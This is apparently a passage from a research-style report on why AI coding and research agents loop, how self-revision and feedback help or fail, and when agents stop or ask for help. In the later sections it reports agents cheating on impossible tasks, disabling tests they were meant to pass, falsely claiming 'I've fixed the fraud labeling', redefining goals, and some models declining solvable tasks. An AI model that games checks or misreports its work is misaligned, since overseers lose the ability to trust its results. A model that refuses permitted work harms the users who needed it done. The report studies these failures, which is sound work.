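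A better test would keep the reports accurate and block only the repeated sequences. Gumaan's study provides a partial check by increasing repetition instead. In its small models, one harness made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, but task success did not change.

The noise result is evidence that a missing idea doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's failures, since the false reports gave the model no useful information about the box. But GPT-4o may have succeeded partly by luck, because a box with only four parts can open after a few arbitrary moves. Zenkri and Brock warn that the higher success rate need not reflect better reasoning, and they note that neither model was state of the art by the time they published.

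### Starting again with a clean context

Removing failed attempts from the context often helps, as it should if they cause later failures. Models kept the running total correct for longer when they saw only the most recent rounds. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its answers with the previous attempt in view, its accuracy gradually fell. Accuracy rose when the model instead solved each problem several times from scratch and the researchers took the most common answer.

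In *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), Gumaan models a task as *T* tool calls that each fail with probability ε, so the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^*T*. In this model, ε is higher when the context contains a failed attempt. Gumaan reports that results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, fit an error rate 7.1 times as high after a failure. If the error rate in a clean context were 1%, a task of ten calls would succeed about 90% of the time on the first attempt and 48% of the time on a retry. Part of the increase in error rate may arise because tasks that fail once tend to be harder.

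But the context also contains information that the agent needs. *TIDE* compared the same agents with and without their histories. In FrozenLake, where the current position shows everything that matters, several models did better without their histories. In WebShop, where an agent has to remember which products it has seen, the history helped. Most of the benefit in these tests came from roughly the last five steps.

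A clean context can even increase repetition. In Gumaan's test, the harness that deleted the failed call and tried again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. Deleting the call restored the context that had led to it, and under greedy decoding the same context always produces the same output. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong worked better, removing 76% of the rise in the call's log-probability. An instruction not to repeat the call had no such effect, perhaps because the instruction has to name the call.

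Deleting the history also doesn't undo what the agent has done. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this point in its title. If the first attempt to repair auth.ts damaged a second file, an agent with a clean context will find the damage but have no record of how it happened.

Some engineers prefer to keep failed actions in the context as evidence. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes their argument and distinguishes errors by the response they call for. An agent can retry after a temporary fault. If the error message gives the correct value, the agent should use it. If nothing can fix the error, the agent should stop and tell the user.

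### More randomness or a larger model

Higher temperature reduced looping in every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested, but they call it a stopgap because it doesn't close the gap in learning. In the maze whose training examples included wrong paths, the model's routes at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the examples perfectly. Randomness can also lower scores, as it did in the joint testing exercise, and it doesn't stop every loop. Duan and colleagues still found repeating digits in long calculations at a temperature of 1.

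Larger models often loop less, as *TIDE*'s loop rates also suggest. Among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 76% of greedy answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 37% from the 32-billion-parameter version. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between size and looping across all their models, but their figures for the same family fall from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models they tested stay near 30% at every size. Size seems to help with steps that a small model finds hard to learn. In the running-total task, thinking protected models from their own earlier errors, but size did not.

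### Which remedy fits which cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the failure without quoting the failed call | Copying of repeated text | Tested only on small models |
| Clean context | Errors in the context | Loses useful findings and can lead to the same first attempt |
| Higher temperature | Preference for an easy step, and copying | Can lower accuracy and supplies no new idea |
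| Larger or better-trained model | Hard steps and missing ideas | May still imitate errors in its context |
| New information from a person or a tool | Missing idea | Someone must know what is missing |
| Repair of the harness | Lost or garbled record | Does nothing for a model that ignores a complete record |

A hard step and a missing idea are difficult to tell apart because they differ only in degree. In the maze formula, the probability of the correct step is (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*, which shrinks toward zero as the number of plausible alternatives grows. One way to tell them apart is to generate many continuations from the point where the agent got stuck. If the correct step appears in a few of them, the model can produce it but rarely does. If it never appears in thousands, the idea is missing for practical purposes, and more attempts are unlikely to help.

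Copying and the influence of earlier errors are also hard to separate, because a failed edit in the context is both text to copy and an example of faulty reasoning. Gumaan could isolate the copying by reading the exact probabilities inside small, openly available models. Outsiders can't do this with the leading commercial models because their developers keep the internals private. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026 either. If one of those models repeats a failed edit to auth.ts, its trajectory alone will rarely show whether copying or the influence of earlier errors caused the repetition.

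## Self-correction: when revising helps and when it does not

After a failed edit to auth.ts, an agent can try to correct itself in two ways. It can reread the edit and judge it without outside feedback, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, or it can use feedback such as a test result, a compiler error or a comment from a person. Studies that mix the two can make models look better at finding their own mistakes than they are, because a failed test already shows that there is a mistake.

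### Noticing, locating and repairing

To correct an error, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault and repair it. A failing test shows that something is wrong but often doesn't show where the fault is. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, had seven models repair their own short Python programs. When the error message named an undefined variable or function, the models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs. When a program ran but gave the wrong result, the message gave little hint of where the fault was, and they repaired about 45%.

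Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, more directly separated finding a fault from repairing it. They gave 538 faulty programs to five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little or no thinking allowed. All five repaired more programs when a person told them the cause than when they had to find it themselves. The models could therefore repair some faults that they could not find on their own.

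A model may notice an error and still not act on it. When the person's diagnosis was deliberately wrong, the models usually labeled it as wrong if asked, but often followed it anyway when repairing the program. However, the researchers asked for labels only on wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have done just as well at labeling.

An agent can rewrite all the code around a fault instead of locating it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that models often do this, even inside Claude Code, and that giving them test results and more attempts did not usually make their edits more precise. Such a rewrite may remove the fault, but it may also break correct code.

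### Why revising can lower accuracy

Suppose that in each round of revision an agent repairs a wrong answer with probability *p* and spoils a right one with probability *q*. If a share *a* of its answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*p*.

The first term is the right answers that survive and the second is the wrong answers that the agent repairs. Accuracy stops changing when the agent spoils as many answers as it repairs, so that *aq* = (1 − *a*)*p*. Solving for *a* gives

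limit = *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.05, the limit is 67%. An agent that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 spoils 4 of them in the first round and repairs 2 of the 20 wrong ones, which leaves 78. After ten rounds it has about 69. The agent is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to repair. If it had started at 50%, the same rates would have raised its accuracy to 52.5% in one round.

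*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separated the two probabilities, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derived the limit for a single question. Two later studies published enough detail to calculate *p* and *q* for real models that revised without outside feedback. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) covers 29 openly available models, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) covers five, some of them much stronger.

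| Model and task | Right at first | *p* | *q* | Right after one revision | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions (Stav and colleagues) | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 35.4% | 37% |
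| Gemini 3 Pro, logic formulas (Stav and colleagues) | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started above the level at which its corrections and new errors would balance. The smaller model's starting score is far below those usually reported for it on this test, so some of its corrections may only have fixed the format of an answer.

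The limits in the table assume that *p* and *q* stay the same in every round, which is unlikely because some questions are much harder than others and the easy errors tend to get fixed first. The formula also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, but an agent's context keeps earlier failures, which can lead to similar ones. Finally, the formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, although an edit to auth.ts can make two tests pass and break a third.

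The formula also doesn't account for stopping. If a reliable test ends the process as soon as the work is right, *q* is zero and the limit is 100%, however small *p* is. Real agents with tests don't reach 100%, mainly because *p* is close to zero for some problems.

### From early doubts to reasoning models

Early reports that models could improve their own answers met strong criticism. As Stav and colleagues recount, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they revised it without outside feedback. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that much of the literature overstated self-correction through unfair comparisons or impractical setups. Some of the reported gains depended on researchers using the answer key to select only wrong answers for revision, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

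Stav and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which revision might work, and revision improved the combined results of their five models on every test. The clearest gains came from logic formulas, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Within a broader reasoning test, revision also helped more on question types that were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. These results fit the early criticism well, since a model that can check an answer needs less outside feedback.

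Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Earlier attempts taught self-correction from written examples, but according to *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), models learned to repair the errors in the examples and not their own, or they learned to write a better first answer and then barely revise it. Reinforcement learning can let a model practice on its own mistakes, and Zhang cites studies in which it improved self-correction. But it isn't enough on its own, since in the Korean study, models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not learn to correct themselves in that language when trained this way.

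Reasoning models also do much of their checking before they give a first answer, so revising afterward may add less. On one set of open reasoning questions, revision raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.7 for DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini replaced only about 0.5% of its right answers with wrong ones there. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while they reason, though Gemini also had less room to improve. Revision can still do harm where checking is hard. On expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced more than a quarter of its right answers with wrong ones.

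### Later repairs bring less

With outside feedback, an agent can keep repairing until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly this stops paying off. They had 18 models write short Python programs and debug them up to five times, and then fitted the curve

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × e^(−*λt*).

*E*₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, *E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of debugging attempt *t*, and *λ* is the decay rate. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 ÷ *λ* attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, *λ* was 0.46, so effectiveness halved after about one and a half attempts. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem in about two attempts, so there was no decay to measure.

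A falling curve doesn't prove that the model is getting worse at debugging. Suppose a model has 100 broken programs. For half of them, it has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and it can never repair the other half. It repairs about 25 programs on the first attempt, 12 on the second and 6 on the third. Its success rate on the programs still broken falls from 25% to 17% to 10%, although its ability hasn't changed.

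Adnan and Kuhn's experiment with fresh starts shows that later attempts don't fail only because the remaining problems are harder. They cleared nine models' histories partway through and kept the total number of attempts at six. When they did this at the point where the decay curve predicted an 80% loss of effectiveness, all nine models solved more problems than before. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 81.7%, but some models gained only a problem or two out of 164.

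Studies from 2026 mostly find that newer models' gains also level off early. In Arimbur's tests, the first two repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73.2% of one problem set at first, 86.6% after two repairs and 90.2% after four, although some of its early failures came from the way the test software extracted the model's code. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed three inexpensive models up to ten repairs, and most of the improvement came from the first three or four.

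Improvement also leveled off when Jaiswal and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnose and repair programs over five rounds. The models got a failing test as feedback each time, and most of the successful repairs came in the first two rounds. The researchers say the remaining programs were not harder and the models' own reasoning had become the obstacle. But successful repairs would also drop off after the early rounds if the remaining programs were harder.

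People's revisions get smaller as well. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) found that the amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next in 401 recent development sessions, and in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed.

The decline is not universal. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tested models on repairing software that would not build on a different type of processor. GPT-5 gained more from its third round than from its second, so a limit of two repairs would have stopped it too soon. When porting software in one direction between the processor types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from repeated rounds. It usually edited the files in the first round and then only rechecked them, without fixing or breaking anything.

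### Agents that reviewed their own research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, first posted in July 2026) shows what can happen when an agent gets plenty of criticism but has no test to pass. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

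Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for experiments. It could also send its draft to a reviewing agent that saw only the draft and the conference's review form. At the end, researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled the engineering almost without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewing agent had never recommended acceptance in any round. (Kirgis and colleagues put the number of rounds at fifteen in one passage and at "dozens" in another.)

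The automated reviews had also found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. An expert objected that the main personality traits in the first paper seemed hand-picked, and the agent had used the same word in its final self-review. In the second paper, the agent tested six statistics as warning signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The expert called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had likewise noted in its self-review that six failures could not support so broad a conclusion.

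The agents responded to criticism, but mostly with small changes. After a harsh first review, the personality agent ran stronger experiments, one of which overturned its main claim. More often, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. The detector agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction again. It spent much of the remaining time on ten rounds of review and revision, all of which ended in a "Weak Reject", and it finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. It could have given the question to a subagent without passing on the failed approaches, but the agents rarely used subagents to start over.

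The agents' main problem was therefore fixing faults, not noticing them. The central faults called for a new experiment or a new idea, and the agents seldom produced either. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of a conclusion. The agents also may not have known which faults mattered most, because the reviews mixed the most serious ones in with minor ones. And they gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

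The reviewing agent may also deserve less credit than it seems to. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right every time. The agent would also have to accept a good paper to show that it can judge quality. The agents had to deliver a paper rather than report failure, which may have pushed them toward writing up negative results.

The study covered only two research questions, too few to show how often agents fail in this way. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some core team members disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In a rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, again produced a weak paper and again got rejections from its automated reviewer. This makes a fault in the original harness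 a less likely explanation for the failure.

Larger studies have found related failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 100 research tasks, points out that nothing in the systems it tested requires a self-review to change the report. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 research submissions from nine agents and found that the agents backtracked too little in 34 and checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one case, an agent's checking program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete because its list left out four that the agent had planned. The reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study was much harsher, perhaps because it saw only the finished paper, not the work that led to it.

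### Is better feedback the remedy?

If models judge their own work poorly, developers could give them better outside feedback instead of trying to improve their judgment. There is good evidence that this can work for programming. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours each on average. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 5 of them at least once in three separate attempts. When it could see the test results after each attempt and revise its work, it solved 11. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 4 to 8. But the feedback came from the benchmark's own tests, and agents rarely have tests that good in ordinary work.

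Revising a solution in response to bad tests can make it worse. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a repair agent fixed 68.3% of software faults at its first attempt, then revised its repairs using the results of tests written by a model. The reported differences imply that before this model was trained in test writing, revising with its tests lowered the success rate to about 64.6%. After the training, its tests raised the rate from 68.3% to 72.6%. With feedback from the benchmark's own tests, which an agent would not normally have, the rate reached 77.6%, so the agent still failed on more than a fifth of the faults.

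Small models may not be able to use good feedback. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters gained no measurable benefit from seeing real test results instead of a bare notice that their program was wrong. The smaller of these models did best when they started again without seeing their failed program. In Arimbur's tests, Llama 3.1 8B also did slightly better with fresh attempts, but Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems by repair and 90.9% with fresh attempts. Together with Feng and colleagues' results, this suggests that feedback becomes more useful as models improve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no clear benefit from telling Claude Sonnet or Haiku 4.5 which tests had failed, but they used only 55 tasks and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

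Kiecker and colleagues go further and conclude that the design of the feedback and the surrounding software influences repair more than the choice of model does. Their evidence is weak. They tested each repair tool on a different set of problems, so differences between tools may be due to differences between problems, and all three models they tested were inexpensive.

Good feedback can lower *q*, because an agent that sees all its tests pass can stop before it spoils the work. Feedback can also raise *p* if it shows where the fault is. But it doesn't help much when the agent has no better idea to try. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study already had reviews that identified the main faults, and the researchers suspect that the agents would not have reached a positive result even with several more weeks.

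## Recognizing that one is stuck: stopping and asking for help

An agent is stuck when its current approach has little chance of success, whether or not the agent recognizes this. It may misjudge its chances or never assess them.

An agent's actions are weak evidence of what it has recognized. It may write that another edit to auth.ts is pointless and make the edit anyway, because it has no other idea or because its instructions give it no way to stop. It may also abandon a hopeless approach without noticing that it is hopeless, since its choice of action is partly random.

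### When another attempt stops being worthwhile

Suppose an agent has an idea for repairing auth.ts. Let *w* be the probability that the idea is workable at all, and *s* the chance that a single attempt succeeds if it is. After *n* failed attempts, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

probability that the idea is workable = *w*(1 − *s*)^*n* ÷ [*w*(1 − *s*)^*n* + (1 − *w*)].

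The term *w*(1 − *s*)^*n* is the probability that the idea is workable but has failed *n* times through bad luck. The term 1 − *w* is the probability that the idea is unworkable, in which case every attempt fails. Multiplying the result by *s* gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds. With *w* = 50% and *s* = 30%, the numbers fall as follows:

| Failures so far | Idea is workable | Next attempt succeeds |
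|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
| 3 | 26% | 8% |
| 4 | 19% | 6% |
| 5 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 3% | 1% |

Whether a 4% chance is worth taking depends on the cost of an attempt and the value of a repair. If an attempt costs $2 and a working repair is worth $40, an attempt pays for itself only when its chance of success is above 5%. An agent with no alternative should therefore stop after the fifth failure.

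The answer changes if the agent has a second idea with only a 25% chance of being workable and, if workable, the same 30% chance of success per attempt. Its first attempt then has a 7.5% chance of succeeding. After three failures, the first idea is still slightly better, with a 7.7% chance on the next attempt, but after four its chance is 5.8%, so the agent should switch. If the second idea then fails once, the chance that its next attempt succeeds drops to 5.7%, and the first idea is again marginally better. Returning to an abandoned approach can therefore be sensible, even though a program that checks for repetition might flag it.

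Asking a person can pay off much earlier. Say that an interruption costs $10 and that the answer gives one last $2 attempt a 90% chance of success. Asking is then worth 0.9 × $40 − $10 − $2 = $24. Another unaided attempt has to improve on that, so it is worthwhile only if

chance of success × ($40 − $24) > $2,

which means a chance above 12.5%. The first attempt qualifies, at 15%, and the second narrowly doesn't. This agent should try once and then ask. If the interruption cost $30, the threshold would fall to 5.6% and the agent should ask only after five failures.

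The formula assumes that each attempt is a fresh try. An agent that resubmits the same edit has almost no chance of success, so its prospects fall faster than the table shows. The agent also has to estimate *w* and *s*, and an optimistic estimate will keep it trying for too long. If it starts out 95% sure the idea is workable, then after five failures it still gives the next attempt a 23% chance of success, and it won't stop until the thirteenth failure.

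### Agents' confidence in their own success

Tests from late 2025 and early 2026 found that models greatly overestimated how often their work was correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a separate copy of each model how likely each finished repair was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%.

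An agent with inflated estimates could still stop at the right time if its confidence fell more on the runs that were going to fail. The usual measure of how well estimates separate successes from failures is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell about as much on the tasks the model went on to solve, and the measure was 0.52. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.64 but overestimated its success by 45 percentage points. An instruction to look for bugs lowered the final estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered them equally for good and bad repairs, which corrected the average but didn't help distinguish good repairs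 from bad ones.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that confidence moved in the other direction. They asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on an easier set of software tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues had the agent assess its own work as it went, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate copy and told it to look for signs of confusion.

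Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so several models accepted too many. A few, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, became more selective after some failures and earned more. The models had to decide without any hidden reasoning, which may have put the stronger ones at a disadvantage.

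An agent's stated confidence may reflect which tasks are hard without reflecting which of its attempts are failing. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 model's stated confidence scored 0.88 in comparisons between different tasks, but 0.65 on the same measure in comparisons between runs of the same task. Counting the steps taken scored 0.75 between runs of the same task, so step count is the more useful signal for when a harness should interrupt such a model.

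Some agents may stop by habit. According to *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about thirty minutes on each programming task, almost regardless of its complexity. Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes, varied its time more with the task, and was more accurate when it first handed back its work (96.8% against 82.0%).

### When an agent's own notes are wrong

An agent with a false belief can stay confident through many failures. In February 2025, Anthropic began publicly broadcasting Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. The game takes far more steps than fit in the model's context, so the harness let the model write notes and read them later. When a note was false, Claude tended to treat it as fact and could stay in the same area for hours. Each failure looked to Claude like poor execution of the plan, even though the plan itself was based on a mistake.

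Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model, had the same trouble playing *Pokémon Blue*. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes how it spent many hours looking for tea, which a guard requires in a remake of the game but which doesn't exist in the original. It still finished the game in May 2025. Its harness gave it more help than Claude's did, so the two runs are a poor basis for comparing the models.

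### Judging correctly and continuing anyway

Better judgment would not be enough if agents didn't act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so, using a search tool that the researchers could make fail. An agent had eight actions to answer a question, and it could answer from memory at any time. After each search, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that asking could not influence the original run.

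The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time but mostly kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, and it chose to answer at that point on only one. When forced to answer then, it was right on 114.

Expecting the next search to work doesn't explain why the small models kept searching. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering. This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models act rationally on their estimates. A likely reason for the difference is that the contracts required an explicit decision to accept or decline each time, while an agent in the middle of a search can issue another query without considering whether to stop.

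Giving the small models more information in the prompt changed when they stopped, but didn't get them to stop because their results were useless. When told they had eight actions, they mostly answered on the eighth, and with sixteen they waited until the sixteenth. Showing them a running count of useless results didn't make them stop in response to it either. A harness rule that forced the model to answer after five useless results in a row did work. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success from 50% to 60%, averaged over conditions in which the tool worked, failed or recovered. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its stopping partly on the evidence without being forced, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have applied.

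*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in coding agents. The researchers took 102 solvable repair tasks and added obstacles, such as a folder the agent could not write to. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the error messages needed to establish this appeared in the tool output in 98.6% of runs, on average within about eight steps. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs continued until the 80-step budget ran out. The presence of these messages doesn't show that the agent had concluded it needed help, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues' direct questions are a useful complement.

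Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents could already end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified, so many apparently needed an explicit invitation to stop. The effect depended heavily on the model. Kimi K2.5 exhausted its budget far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra had never exhausted theirs, and Qwen3-Coder-30B used the new tool in only a fifth of the runs where it should have.

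For that last model, the researchers had the harness detect telltale combinations of errors and remind the agent to review what it could still do. The agent then asked for help in 42.5% of the blocked runs, up from 16.3%. When a request got the obstacle removed, the agent could finish the repair, and overall success on these tasks rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

A request also has to be useful to the person who receives it. In nearly every request in the main experiment, the agent named the obstacle and the help it needed, but in 36% of requests it gave an incomplete account of what it had already changed or tested. The recipient would have to read the trajectory to find out.

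### Asking for missing information

Sometimes the agent needs a fact that only the user has. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or blurred three to five such facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task required a count of "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work, and it could then ask a simulated colleague questions. No task could be solved without the missing facts.

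The four models tested in April 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the facts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

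Newer models do much better. On December 5, 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked second with 77.3, on what appears to be the same three-attempt measure. These scores are close to what the April models achieved with full information. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in this ranking, well above the 24% reported in April, so the testing has probably changed and only scores within the ranking are comparable. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Even so, a doubling since Opus 4.6 is good evidence that models have become better at asking for help when invited to.

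Without such an invitation, agents still ask much less. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, made 48 tasks vague or incomplete in various ways and ran them with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. Agents stopped to ask a person for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The models were the same, so how often agents ask depends in good part on the harness. Neither benchmark shows how often agents such as Claude Code ask questions in everyday work.

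The low rates do not all reflect poor judgment. When a task omitted a restriction, such as a ban on using certain files, the agents completed 77.5% of the runs and broke the restriction in every completed one. An agent may have had no sign that the restriction existed, and so no reason to ask about it. Missing goals are easier to notice. For tasks with missing goals, Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the agents' questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

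### Tasks that cannot be done

Impossible tasks most directly test whether an agent can recognize that it is stuck, because every further attempt is wasted. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 such tasks by removing from each one the tools that three strong models had all used to solve it. Human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. Each agent had to say before starting whether the task was feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the tasks, and the small Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%.

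A model can also have a low rate of wrongly continuing because it refuses readily in general. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rates, but they also succeeded least often on the original, solvable tasks, at about 50% compared with 57% to 60% for the others. Some of that difference may come from solvable tasks that they declined.

Other tests give a stuck agent the chance to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), no honest solution can pass, so an agent that passes must have cheated. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more than weaker ones. That pattern need not continue. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports cheating in 0.8% of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, and in 62.8% of runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

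Agents that are stuck may also cheat. In Chen and colleagues' blocked tasks, some agents tried unsafe workarounds, such as disabling the tests they were supposed to pass. Every case the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. Giving agents the tool for requesting help cut the share of runs with such attempts from 3.9% to 0.7%. An agent that can admit failure seems to have less reason to fake success. This also matters for tests of autonomy, because undetected cheating inflates scores for how long a task an agent can handle.

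### Giving up early and claiming success

An agent can also stop too soon. In the joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues found that agents gave up more often than they repeated themselves, and that they often repeated themselves just before quitting. In Zhang, Wan and colleagues' search test, letting Qwen3-32B reason at length made it stop earlier regardless of the evidence. When the search tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of the questions before seeing a real result.

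False claims of success are harder to detect because the work often contains real improvements. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, includes a task with faulty fraud labels. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problem than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known faults remained, and it failed the task. Sonnet fixed one bug, added checks to expose the remaining problems and explained what it could not repair without the actual data, so a user could safely act on its report.

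An agent may also redefine the goal so that it no longer counts as stuck. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, one research agent failed to build a working detector and argued instead that none could exist.

### Why fewer loops can be a bad sign

All of these responses reduce repetition. An agent that quits at the first error, cheats or reports success too early will hardly ever loop, and one that tries random alternatives may also avoid loops. In *TIDE*'s household tasks, the small model Phi-4 spent 0.2% of its actions on loops and completed 25.0% of the tasks, while the larger gpt-oss-120b spent 9.5% on loops and completed 50.7%.

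Better measures judge a request for help by whether the situation requires it. Chen and colleagues' test includes temporary faults that clear after one or two retries and obstacles that only a person can remove, so an agent that always asks for help at the first error fails on the temporary faults, and one that never asks fails on the rest. When GPT-5.6 Terra had a tool for requesting help, it made about nine fewer pointless calls per run on the obstacles that needed a person, but its success on the temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. That drop was not statistically significant, but in nine of the runs Terra had asked for help without attempting a repair, although the fault would have cleared on its own.

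## Does novelty cause the stalls?

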